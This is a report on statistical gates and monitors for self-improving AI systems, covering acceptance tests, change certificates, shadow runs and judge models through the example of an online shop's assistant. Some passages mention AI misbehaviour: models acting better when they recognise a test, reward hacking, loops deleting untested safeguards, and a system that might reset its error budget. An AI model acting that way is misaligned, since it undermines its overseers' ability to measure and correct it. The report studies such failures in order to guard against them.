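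The predicted rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 rather than 1.7 cases per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce. Very rare failures are a more basic limit, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. A deliberate search may uncover it, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such a search finds where a model fails without showing how probable the failure is.

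Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small test sets instead. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that it produces the harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if the query looks safe when tried once. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one. They then extend the line to forecast the p of the riskiest query in a much larger set. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and because the line is fitted to only ten points, it can vary considerably between test sets.

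Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a rare harmful reply to one particular request. They build an unsafe version of the model, sample from it, and weight each reply x by p(x)/q(x), where p and q are the probabilities of that reply under the original and unsafe versions. The sum of the harmful replies' weights, divided by the total number of samples, is an unbiased estimate of the original's harm rate. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and 500 samples could measure rates of around one in 10,000. The estimate can be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely gives some kind of harmful reply that the original does give, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage.

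At 500 samples each, the shop's 20 identity probes would take 10,000 runs. Sampling this heavily may be practical for the worst harms but not for the whole suite. The technique also requires access to the model's internal activations, which a shop that rents its model would not normally have.

### Showing that harm is below a limit

A test that finds no significant harm may be too small to detect it. *PresenceBench* (2026), which studies how models adapt to a user's state, reports safety failures in 6 of 72 cases with its orchestration policy and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.116), but the 95% interval runs from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures with the policy to 15.7 more. The paper does not claim that the policy reduces or improves safety. A gate that blocked only statistically significant harm would still accept the policy. Such a gate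 is also easier to pass when its suite is smaller, since with ten probes hardly any loss is significant.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the candidate. Before seeing any results, the operator chooses δ, the limit that an increase in the failure rate must stay below. The test starts from the assumption that the true increase is at least δ, and it accepts the candidate only if the results make that implausible. Suppose that among n shared probes there are b new failures and c new passes. The estimated increase is d = (b − c)/n, with a standard error of approximately

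s = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The gate accepts a candidate if d + 1.645s < δ. A candidate whose true increase is δ or more then has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose the shop sets δ at 1.5 points for ordinary requests. On 300 requests, the candidate newly fails five and newly passes four, so d is 0.33 points, s is 1 point and the upper limit is 1.98 points. The gate rejects the candidate because the upper limit exceeds δ. On 1,200 requests with the same proportions, 20 and 16, d is unchanged, but the larger sample reduces s to 0.5 points and the upper limit to 1.16, which is enough evidence for the gate to accept the candidate.

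The formula is unreliable when very few results change. If none do, s is zero and a suite of ten probes appears to prove that no harm is possible. An exact method avoids this. If the probes show no new failures, the rule of three puts the upper bound on their rate at about 3/n, so showing that the increase is below δ takes about 3/δ probes. For a limit of 0.1% on refunds to strangers, that means 3,000 identity probes. The shop can still block a change after one confirmed new failure on a much smaller set, but passing that check doesn't show that the rate is below 0.1%.

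*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a non-inferiority rule for a coding agent that writes short notes to itself. A new note must improve results on hidden tests for its own type of task. For each earlier group of tasks, the 95% lower limit on the change in pass rate must be at least −0.02. The researchers compute these limits by bootstrapping, or resampling the observed differences many times.

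But a group may contain only four tasks. If the note makes no difference on any of them, every resample also shows zero difference and the lower limit is exactly zero, even though four unharmed tasks are compatible with harm on about half of all similar tasks. Over 27 runs, the agent accumulated 63 notes with no observed harmful acceptance, which is encouraging. But if the 63 decisions count as independent, then by the rule of three the true harmful-acceptance rate could still be nearly 5%.

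### Which probes the proposer may see

The proposer needs to see some failures to learn from them, but once it has seen a probe, it may pass by storing the answer. The gate therefore needs probes the proposer hasn't seen, to test whether the improvement carries over. Scores on these probes become slightly inflated because the gate keeps candidates that happened to do well on them, and the bias grows with repeated use. An unbiased measurement requires a third set of probes that has never been used in any decision.

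Cheng and colleagues separate their tasks in this way. In each round the agent works on four discovery tasks and uses the feedback to write a note, which the gate tests on four different tasks. Some of the gate's tests are private, and the agent's prompts never include them or previously rejected notes. Other tests are metamorphic, meaning they check a relationship between outputs without needing the right answer. For example, a sorting program should return the same list however its input is shuffled. After every decision the researchers score the agent on a fixed bank of checkpoint tasks, and at the end they use a separate final bank. Neither set of scores influences an update.

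The shop could give its assistant 100 practice probes and keep the 300 for the gate. It could also set aside 500 randomly chosen real requests, which staff would label and use only once a quarter for measurement. If staff used the quarterly result to choose between two versions, those 500 requests would become gate probes, and the shop would need new ones for measurement.

All paraphrases of a situation should go into the same set, or the practice probes will reveal the gate probes. Gate probes based on past incidents should use different names, different products and a different order of events, because the assistant may have the original conversation in its notes.

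### Declaring in advance what an update may change

A candidate can also pass all these tests while changing behaviour that its update was not meant to affect. Usama and Qadir measure these unintended changes directly. Their method would provide evidence for the pre-approved change plans that American and European regulators accept, since those plans rely on the assumption that an update changes only what the company declared.

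Before training, the developer defines a region E of inputs that the update may affect, such as medical questions. The developer also publishes a fingerprint of the definition, so that nobody can redraw the region afterwards. Usama and Qadir call this region a declared change envelope. Leakage is the share of decisions that change outside it:

λ(E) = P(the two versions decide differently | the input is outside E).

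A certificate is a claim that λ(E) is at most ε. The procedure has a chance of at most α of certifying an update that exceeds this limit. Because the procedure only compares the two versions' answers, it can use real requests that nobody has labelled. For ε = 2% and α = 5%, the rule of three requires 150 unchanged answers in a row. Usama and Qadir's two methods require 172 and 451, but both let the auditor look at results as they arrive and stop at any point. The first tests only a limit fixed in advance, while the second covers every possible limit at once and needs more answers because it has to adapt to a leakage rate that nobody knows beforehand.

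The tests used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas, and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most ordinary updates changed answers well outside their region. The medical update to Qwen2.5-7B changed 9.9% of answers outside medicine, whereas rerunning the unchanged model in different batches changed only 0.7%. Another update, which taught the model to file science and technology news under business, changed 21.8% of answers outside news classification. The model had partly learned to prefer the letter C, which was always the business option in training.

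Anchoring, an extra training term that penalises departures from the old model's answers on unlabelled prompts in the same format, worked best. It cut the leakage of these two updates to 3.3% and 1.6%, and a stronger setting cut it further. On the two main models, the anchored medical, legal and news updates were all certified at 5% after 200 to 1,750 questions, while none of the versions without anchoring were. The result held when the researchers retrained the updates and tested them on questions reserved until the end. It did not carry over to Mistral-7B, where most attempts to certify updates at 5% failed.

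A certificate limits leakage, which includes any changed decision outside the region, even an improvement. The limit applies to an average, so it can hide large changes in a small group of questions. One anchored update that replaced selected facts changed only 5.3% of answers outside its region, but it changed about 90% of the answers to closely related questions about other people and things. The shop would therefore need a separate certificate for identity checks.

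Open-ended conversation cannot yet be certified. On 2,000 chat prompts, running the unchanged model with a different batch size altered the substance of 11–21% of replies, according to a judging model, and no update could be certified even at 10%. The shop could certify its assistant's decisions to refund, refuse or hand over a customer, but not the content of the assistant's replies.

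## How can a gate tell a real improvement from a lucky score?

A certificate can show that an update did not change refund decisions, but not that it improved the assistant. The online shop's first candidate passed eight probes that the incumbent failed and failed two that the incumbent passed, a net gain of six. Many self-improving systems would keep it because their gates use greedy acceptance, which means adopting any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on a validation set.

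If the candidate were no better, and each of the ten changed results were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, it would still score higher 38% of the time. If the assistant proposed one such change a night for 30 nights, greedy acceptance would adopt about 11 of them, and the log would list each as an improvement.

Reusing the same 300 probes every night makes this worse, because each proposal builds on a version whose score is already partly due to luck on those probes. Even if the assistant never reads a probe, every acceptance or rejection gives it some information about which changes suit this set. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results on a dataset shape the hypotheses later tested on it, so the usual error rates no longer hold. ZayxShawn likens it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps those that reach significance.

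### Betting on the results that changed

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, asks for more evidence before it accepts a change. It works through the test items one at a time:

1. The incumbent and the candidate both answer the item.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, PACE skips the item as a tie.
3. If only the candidate is right, the item is a win. If only the incumbent is right, it is a loss.
4. PACE updates a running measure of evidence, E, which starts at 1.
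5. It accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the operator is willing to risk. If the items run out first, the incumbent stays.

The update in step 4 works like a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and stakes a fixed fraction λ of his money on each changed result being a win:

E ← E × (1 + λ) after a win, and E ← E × (1 − λ) after a loss.

If the candidate is no better, a win is at most as likely as a loss, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. Statisticians call a running total with this property an e-process. Ville's inequality states that an e-process starting at 1 has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. For example, take α = 0.05. A gambler who starts with £1 and stops on reaching £20 still has at most £1 on average, so his chance of reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20.

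The inequality holds at every point in the test, so PACE can check E after each item and stop early. This makes the test "anytime-valid". Ordinary significance tests aren't, because checking one repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises the error rate.

ZayxShawn sets α to 0.05 and λ to 0.5. E must therefore reach 20, and each win multiplies it by 1.5 while each loss halves it. A candidate with no losses needs eight wins, since seven bring E to only 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6. A candidate with one loss needs ten, since nine bring E to only 19.2 and ten bring it to 28.8.

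The shop's candidate has eight wins and two losses, so E finishes at 6.4 and PACE would normally keep the incumbent. But if all eight wins come before either loss, E passes 20 at the eighth win, and PACE accepts the candidate without running the two identity probes that it fails. In a random order, this happens one time in 45. A gate that stops early therefore needs a separate rule for severe harms, and must run all the probes for those harms before it accepts any candidate.

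### What PACE achieved

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models' weights stayed fixed, and a second model proposed edits to their prompts. The gate reused the same 40 questions, mostly school mathematics problems, and ZayxShawn audited each accepted edit on 120 other questions. An accepted edit counted as a false acceptance if audited accuracy did not rise, and as harmful if that accuracy fell.

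In the controlled test, the starting prompt contained a damaging instruction, so removing it was a known, large improvement. Over five runs with each of the two larger models, greedy acceptance adopted three or more edits per run on average. Of these edits, 30–42% were false, including 10–33% that were harmful. PACE adopted only the real improvement in every run. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up equally accurate with either gate. The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 74 percentage points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, but the greedy runs varied too much for five runs to establish a difference in the average.

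In another test, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run. Greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the audit labelled 72–100% of them false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE adopted fewer than one edit per run, and accuracy stayed roughly the same. These figures come from three runs per model, and with only 120 audit questions, a single answer can decide whether an edit counts as false.

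PACE can also miss part of a real improvement. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, removing it raised the score by about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of those points. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful.

### Why the 5% limit does not cover a whole run

PACE limits the risk of a false acceptance for each candidate separately. If the shop's assistant proposed 30 changes in a row that were no better than the incumbent, PACE could accept an average of 1.5 of them. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance could reach 79%.

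Even the 5% limit for a single candidate depends on the assumption that, if the candidate is no better, its next changed result is no more likely to be a win than a loss, given everything that has happened so far. Reused probes can break this assumption. Suppose one of the 300 probes concerns a cracked blue kettle, and the gate once accepted a note about kettles because it fixed that probe. The assistant may go on to write more notes about kettles, which do well on that probe but help hardly any real customers. A bet that would be fair on fresh requests then favours the candidate on the reused probes, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the 5% limit.

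Choosing among several candidates weakens the limit too. If the assistant drafts four notes a night, none of them an improvement, and the gate tests each at 5%, the chance that at least one passes can reach 19%. Testing only the highest-scoring note doesn't solve this if the same results are used to select it and to test it. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee holds for each decision, not for the whole run, and treats the effects of reuse as something to measure.

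### The winner's curse

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured those effects. The winner's curse is the tendency of the best of several noisy scores to overstate the quality of whatever earned it. Hu and Tang give its expected size when a loop picks the best of K candidates on fresh test items. If s is the spread of the candidates' true effects, e is the chance error that differs between candidates, and σ² = s² + e², the overstatement is

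(1 − s²/σ²) × σ × κ,

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If four notes are equally good and each score has a chance error of one point, the best will look about one point better than it is. With sixteen notes, the gap grows to nearly two points. The overstatement shrinks when the candidates really do differ, because the highest scorer is then more likely to be the best.

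For reused items, Hu and Tang had to rely on experiments. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, for classifying questions, classifying banking messages and solving school mathematics problems. The researchers measured true accuracy on another 600 questions that played no part in any decision. They fixed their hypotheses in a written plan beforehand and ran each main setting eight times.

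With greedy acceptance and 16 reused items, the final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Larger sets reduce this error, but deleting a safeguard that no item tests can still raise even a precise score.

The overstatement can make a loop look successful when it has made no progress. In a further experiment, a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that already worked well. After loops with 16 items, its selection scores rose by 12.5 points for sorting questions and 14.1 points for sorting banking messages, but its true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the questions and did not change on the messages. Each figure is an average of four runs.

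Stricter acceptance rules might seem the obvious remedy, but none that Hu and Tang tried reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, they found:

- An exact paired test at the 5% level gave up 7.4 points of improvement on sorting questions with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.
- Choosing a candidate on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, a difference that could be due to chance.
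- A rule that used a pilot run to estimate how good proposals usually are ended 2.1 points below it, also within chance at the usual 5% level.

One reason is that a strict test on 16 items has little chance of detecting a real improvement. PACE requires at least eight more wins than losses, which a set that small rarely provides. Hu and Tang tried the published version of PACE only on isolated decisions, so their whole-run results do not cover it. Another possible reason is that greedy acceptance becomes stricter by accident. Once it accepts a lucky version, that version's inflated score is hard to beat, and later candidates fail even if they are slightly better. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data are consistent with lock-in, but their experiments don't isolate it as the cause.

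These results weaken the claim that a statistical gate makes a system more capable. They are less informative about safety, because average accuracy on three sorting and arithmetic tasks does not distinguish an ordinary mistake from a serious one, such as sending a refund to a stranger. An operator may reasonably give up a few points of improvement to prevent that refund.

Hu and Tang correct the reported gain by setting aside 64 items that never influence a decision and scoring both the starting version and the current one on them. This removes the average bias. In their loops with 16 items, it took only a tenth as many evaluations as the search itself and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a small improvement, which would take a few hundred items.

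### Making a regression cost more than a gain

PACE weights wins and losses equally, but losses may matter more to users, because they have come to rely on what already works. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore penalizes breaking a solved item more than it rewards solving a new one.

SAGE compares the two versions on the same items and counts w wins and ℓ losses. It accepts a candidate only if it passes three checks:

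- **Weighted gain:** w − λℓ must be above zero. Here λ is the price of a loss and is at least 1; it has nothing to do with the bet size in PACE.
- **Reliability:** the wins must outweigh the losses by more than chance would explain.
- **Damage:** the losses must not exceed a set share of the items that the incumbent solves.

For the reliability check, a candidate breaks even when wins make up λ/(1 + λ) of its changed results. That is one half if λ is 1 and two thirds if λ is 2. SAGE calculates the probability of getting at least w wins if the candidate were exactly at break-even, and requires it to be below α. For three possible results, the probabilities are:

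| Wins and losses | Rise in total score | Probability with λ = 1 | Probability with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 0.36 | Not needed: the weighted gain is −1 |
| 8 and 2 | 6 | 0.055 | 0.30 |
| 8 and 0 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

The middle row shows the shop's candidate. Its six extra passes narrowly miss the 5% level even when a loss counts no more than a win, and they fall far short when a loss counts double. A candidate with eight wins and no losses would pass under either weighting.

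Wang and colleagues added SAGE to SkillOpt, a system in which an agent improves a written skill document, and compared it with SkillOpt's greedy gate. They tested four language models on five benchmarks and gave both gates the same number of proposals. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the edits SAGE accepted broke a smaller share of the items the agent could already solve, and in the remaining one the shares were equal. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a test of office document questions, the share was 42.8% with the greedy gate and zero with SAGE. Final scores were higher with SAGE in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing results item by item accounted for 6.20 of those points, and the statistical test added the other 2.53.

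Strict gates did much better here than in Hu and Tang's study. The two studies use different tasks, models and methods of proposing changes, any of which could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' tables also give no error ranges, so it is hard to tell how much the scores would vary across repeated runs. They also reuse the validation set, and they state that their guarantee covers only a single comparison.

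SAGE applies the same penalty to every item. It penalizes the shop's candidate no more for missing an identity check than for giving a wrong answer about delivery times, so it would still need a separate rule for the probes that must never fail.

### An error budget for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter target, which is to keep the chance of even one false acceptance below a limit δ over a run of any length. A false acceptance means accepting an update whose true effect is zero or negative. The Statistical Gödel Machine relies on statistical evidence instead of the proof that the original Gödel machine required, and it treats δ as a budget, with each test using up part of it.

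One way to divide the budget is to give the k-th test an error rate of

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

These rates never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the chances for the separate tests, so it is also at most δ. This holds even if the tests are not independent.

Later tests have to meet a rapidly falling error rate. If δ is 0.05 and each test uses PACE's bet, the requirement grows as follows:

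| Test | Error rate | E must reach | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 31 |

The required number of wins rises slowly, so the scheme is less demanding than the error rates suggest. But on a test set of practical size, a small improvement may fall well short of 19 more wins than losses.

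The guarantee holds only if the gate freezes the candidate and sets the error rate before it looks at the confirming evidence, and if that evidence is valid despite everything the loop has already learned. New random requests would meet the second condition, but reusing the same 300 probes every night would not. Failed tests also use up the budget, and restarting the program must not restore it. These controls must all be in the protected layer, because a system that could reset its test count could give itself unlimited chances.

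Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a small numerical problem in which they knew the true effect of every change. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds, a gate that relied on a quick eight-item comparison made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none and solved slightly more tasks, 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A gate that tested every candidate at the 5% significance level, with no error budget for the whole run, also made no false acceptances and used fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

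In other simulations, the budget did reduce the share of runs with a false acceptance, from 3.35–3.95% when each test used 5% to 0.15–0.20%. But at least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs where the false acceptances had no effect, so the budget prevented very little harm. It also blocked useful changes, and final performance was lower in all four versions of the simulation.

### How the gates compare over 30 rounds

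Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared these approaches in one loop. They let DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash revise their prompts, memory and workflow for 30 rounds, on two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark. They repeated every run five times, using 200 validation examples for the gates and 300 others for measurement.

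Their own gate, TRUST, relaxes the run-level target by limiting the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad, instead of the chance of accepting any. Each acceptance therefore allows a more lenient test later, because one mistake among ten accepted updates is a smaller share than one among two. A language model also reviews each proposal and suggests how much of the error budget to use on it. Poor suggestions waste some of the budget but cannot break the limit.

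These are the averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark:

| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted updates that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0%, as it accepted nothing |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, which differ in how they calculate uncertainty, accepted a total of three updates in the experiment. A budget that covers the entire run can therefore be so strict that the system hardly improves.

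PACE and TRUST nearly eliminated false acceptances, but this had little effect on the average result. PACE ended with a smaller gain than greedy acceptance in four of the six combinations. TRUST had the largest gain in four and greedy acceptance in the other two, but TRUST's average lead over greedy acceptance was only 1.2 points. The clearer benefit was steadier performance during a run. The largest fall from an earlier level averaged 5 points with greedy acceptance and 0.05 with TRUST. This steadiness may matter more than the final score for a service with live customers.

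### Gates around a frozen model

Limiting what a system can change also reduces what its gate has to judge. SEA, described in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), never changes its base language model. It can adjust only the harness around the model and a small component that chooses among short strategy instructions. Controllers outside the agent test proposed changes, and each decision is recorded with the evidence and how much of a fixed error budget it used.

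To test an edit to the harness, SEA's design runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence limit for the difference in reward. It then subtracts an allowance for the edit's effect on the data the agent will later generate and learn from. The edit passes if the result is no worse than a small tolerated loss.

A gate can only choose among what the model already does, so if a frozen model always fails a task in the same way, the gate has nothing better to choose. SEA therefore has the model search for repairs in small steps and write its own tests from a bug description. A test counts only if it fails on the unrepaired code, which rules out tests that would pass any code.

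Sengupta evaluated SEA on 52 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. With the full set of mechanisms, GLM 5.2 solved 28 tasks instead of 24, and a GPT model solved 34 instead of 29. Each figure comes from a single run. A final lead of four or five tasks would not meet PACE's standard for accepting a change, whatever the numbers of wins and losses behind it. The live system also left out the gate for harness edits because it took too long, so these scores are not evidence that this gate works. Sengupta also acknowledges that, although each statistical component has a published basis, nobody has proved that the combination stays safe when the agent produces the data the gate uses to judge it.

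### Proving a gain or ruling out a harm

PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine accept a change only if there is evidence that it helps. SEA's harness gate and TRUST accept a change if there is evidence that it does not reduce performance by more than a set amount, as in the non-inferiority tests for fixed probes. The choice of standard affects which updates can pass and how much evidence they need.

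Suppose the shop's assistant shortens a long instruction, and the new version answers correctly in exactly the same cases as the old one. Every result is then a tie. PACE skips ties, so E stays at 1 and the shorter version can never pass, even if it makes the assistant cheaper to run.

For TRUST, ties are evidence. It bets against the claim that the candidate loses at least ε on average, and an unchanged result is better than that claim predicts. It first converts each difference in score, D, from a scale of −1 to 1 into Y = (1 + D)/2. The claim then says that the average of Y is at most p = (1 − ε)/2. With a bet of η, each result multiplies E by

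1 + η(Y − p)/p.

For a tie, Y is 0.5. If ε is 10 percentage points and η is 0.5, each tie raises E by 5.6%, and 56 ties bring it to 20. If ε is one point, reaching 20 takes 595 ties. Ruling out a small loss therefore takes far more data than ruling out a large one.

In their experiments, Gao and colleagues set ε to 10 points and the permitted share of bad updates to 30%. The formal guarantee is quite weak, since it only means that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates lose 10 points or more. The observed results were far better, but a team relying on the formal guarantee would need stricter values and more evidence.

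TRUST also includes a correction for reused items, which PACE lacks. As the chance grows that the next item has appeared in an earlier test, TRUST raises p, so the same result counts for less. At the setting Gao and colleagues used, the correction accounts for reuse inflating the difference in score by up to two points. In one set of runs, accepted updates that brought no improvement fell from 23% without the correction to zero with one three times the usual strength. But the guarantee holds only if the true inflation stays within the allowance, and Gao and colleagues cannot determine the right allowance from the data.

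The shop could use both kinds of test on one candidate. For a note about missing parcels, it should require evidence that the note improves replies about missing parcels, since otherwise there is no reason to adopt it. For returns, delivery questions and identity checks, the shop only needs to rule out harm, with a much smaller tolerance for identity checks.

Tolerating small losses creates a risk that requiring proven gains avoids. If the gate compares each candidate with the latest incumbent and accepts a loss of up to one point, ten successive updates could each pass and together lower the assistant's score by ten points. Wu and colleagues note that statisticians studying updates to medical software have described this gradual decline, which they call bio-creep.

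## What does a shadow evaluator add?

All of these gates depend on test items that somebody chose in advance and on whatever scores the answers. Three further checks address those weaknesses. People use the word "shadow" for all of them, because they run beside the live system without affecting its users:

- a shadow run, in which the candidate answers copies of real requests;
- a frozen earlier version of the system, which answers the same requests to provide a baseline;
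- a shadow evaluator, which is a separate model that judges the answers.

The online shop could combine these methods by giving yesterday's requests to both tonight's candidate and last month's assistant, and having a third model judge the replies. The methods find different faults, though, so one can't replace another.

### The candidate on copied requests

A shadow run covers requests that nobody thought to write a probe for, such as a refund for a gift that someone else bought. It also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues reran recorded ChatGPT conversations with unreleased models and had GPT-5.2 guess whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for the rerun conversations was within a factor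 of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test, as the imaginary CodeBot might, would have less opportunity to do so in a shadow run.

The candidate has to write a reply to every copied request, and something has to score it. Tool calls are harder to simulate. The candidate has no access to real payments, so once it calls the refund tool, its next step depends on an invented result. Williams and colleagues had another model write the tools' responses for about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. They gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. When the simulating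 model lacked those aids, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

A shadow run can't show how people would have reacted. If the candidate asks for an order number in a new way, the copied conversation contains only the customer's answer to the old wording, so the run has to stop there or simulate the customer's reply. Williams and colleagues stop after one reply. In early trials, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. However, replaying old conversations would not reveal customers telling each other that the shop now refunds without an order number.

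Only live use provides that evidence, so a shadow run can't replace the small live release that follows it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24–48 hours while watching errors and user feedback.

### A frozen version as the baseline

A candidate can beat the incumbent and still be worse than a version from last month. Keeping a reference snapshot, a frozen and approved earlier version, lets the operator ask whether all the updating has been worthwhile. (The same comparison, repeated over many updates, can reveal slow drift.)

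Cheng and colleagues included such a baseline, a copy that never learned anything, in their study of a coding agent that writes notes to itself. In one arrangement, the agent applied each accepted note to every task, not only to the type that had prompted it. Over eight runs, the gate accepted eight notes. All eight were harmless on hidden tests of their own type of task, but six lowered the score across all nine types. The agent averaged 0.713, while the copy that never learned averaged 0.775. A gate that compared each note only with the previous version on the tasks at hand would have logged eight successes. In a larger set of 27 runs, the averages were 0.785 with learning and 0.793 without. Chance could explain that gap, so it is safer to conclude that gated learning brought no benefit here than that it did harm.

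Stored answers from the snapshot are enough for fixed probes, but the snapshot has to answer every new request used in the comparison, which adds another set of model calls. The old model must also remain available, which a company that rents its model can't guarantee.

When the candidate differs from the snapshot, the candidate may be right. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, the snapshot will give the wrong answer and the candidate the right one. The two can also agree on a wrong answer if both inherited the same mistake.

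### One reply, from principle to verdict

A judging model can assess things that a program can't easily check, such as whether a reply misleads the customer. Suppose a shadow run includes a request from a customer who says a parcel never arrived, wants a refund and can't find the order number. The incumbent asks for the delivery postcode. The candidate apologises and promises an immediate refund.

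The judge starts from a written principle: "Never promise or issue a refund until the customer has shown that the order is theirs." This leaves too much room for interpretation, so the operator turns it into a scoring question: "Before the refund or promise, did the customer give a detail that matches the order? Answer yes, no or can't tell, and quote the line." If no refund was promised or issued, the question doesn't apply. The exact wording matters. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, the judge at first gave no credit to an agent that blocked a dangerous step but finished the safe ones, so the researchers had to add that case to the instructions.

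Here the answer for the candidate is no. The judge then compares the candidate's reply with the incumbent's, without being told which version wrote which, and chooses the first, the second or a tie. The comparison is useful because a judge who is equally lenient towards both versions can still rank them correctly. But it can't replace the scoring question, since a judge might prefer the candidate's reply for its warmth.

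The judge then compares the same replies in the opposite order. If its choice changes, the gate records no verdict. This may happen often. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of openly available models and found that 55.4% of choices reversed when the order changed. It scores a reversed pair as a tie, which removes the effect of position but also discards any real preference the judge had. The shop should therefore measure a judge's reversal rate before relying on it.

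Cases without a verdict go to a member of staff, along with any "can't tell" on the identity question. With 2,000 copied requests a night and 3% unresolved, that is 60 cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes another approach, Trust-or-Escalate, which passes a case to a human when a single model's confidence is low. Neither rule catches a judge that is confidently and consistently wrong, so staff should also check a random sample of settled cases.

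Running a strong judge on every item can be expensive. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a cheap judge to score every item and a stronger one to score a sample. At Li's prices, a call to the cheap judge costs $0.000195 and a call to the strong one costs $0.00156, eight times as much. The chance of calling the strong judge can rise as evidence of a fault builds up. In tests with a simulated fault confined to one topic, this monitoring cost 21–43% as much as using the strong judge on every item. At the top of that range, it still failed to detect the fault in 28% of runs.

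Before letting an evaluator block releases, the operator can run it in shadow and record what it would have blocked. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) did this with an automatic observer for a live agent. On the first day, a rule against repeated boilerplate text fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. Without a repair, the rule would have raised the same false alarm every day. After the repair, the observer raised no alarms for 26 days. This is good evidence that the repair removed the false alarm, but it reveals little about whether the observer would catch a real fault.

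### How often judges are wrong

On some tasks, judging models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), human raters and a model decided whether replies broke specific rules. The model agreed with the raters 86.7% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. In *AgentAbstain*, the judge differed from the human majority on only 4 of 200 items. In all four, it marked the agent as having held back when the majority thought it hadn't. A gate that used this judge would slightly overstate how cautious its candidates were.

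An AI judge's accuracy on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two replies. The models averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark for judges, but 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons where guessing would score 50%. Some of the gap may reflect debatable labels, but a gate most needs a judge for safety, so the RewardBench figure is a poor guide to how well a judge would do in a gate.

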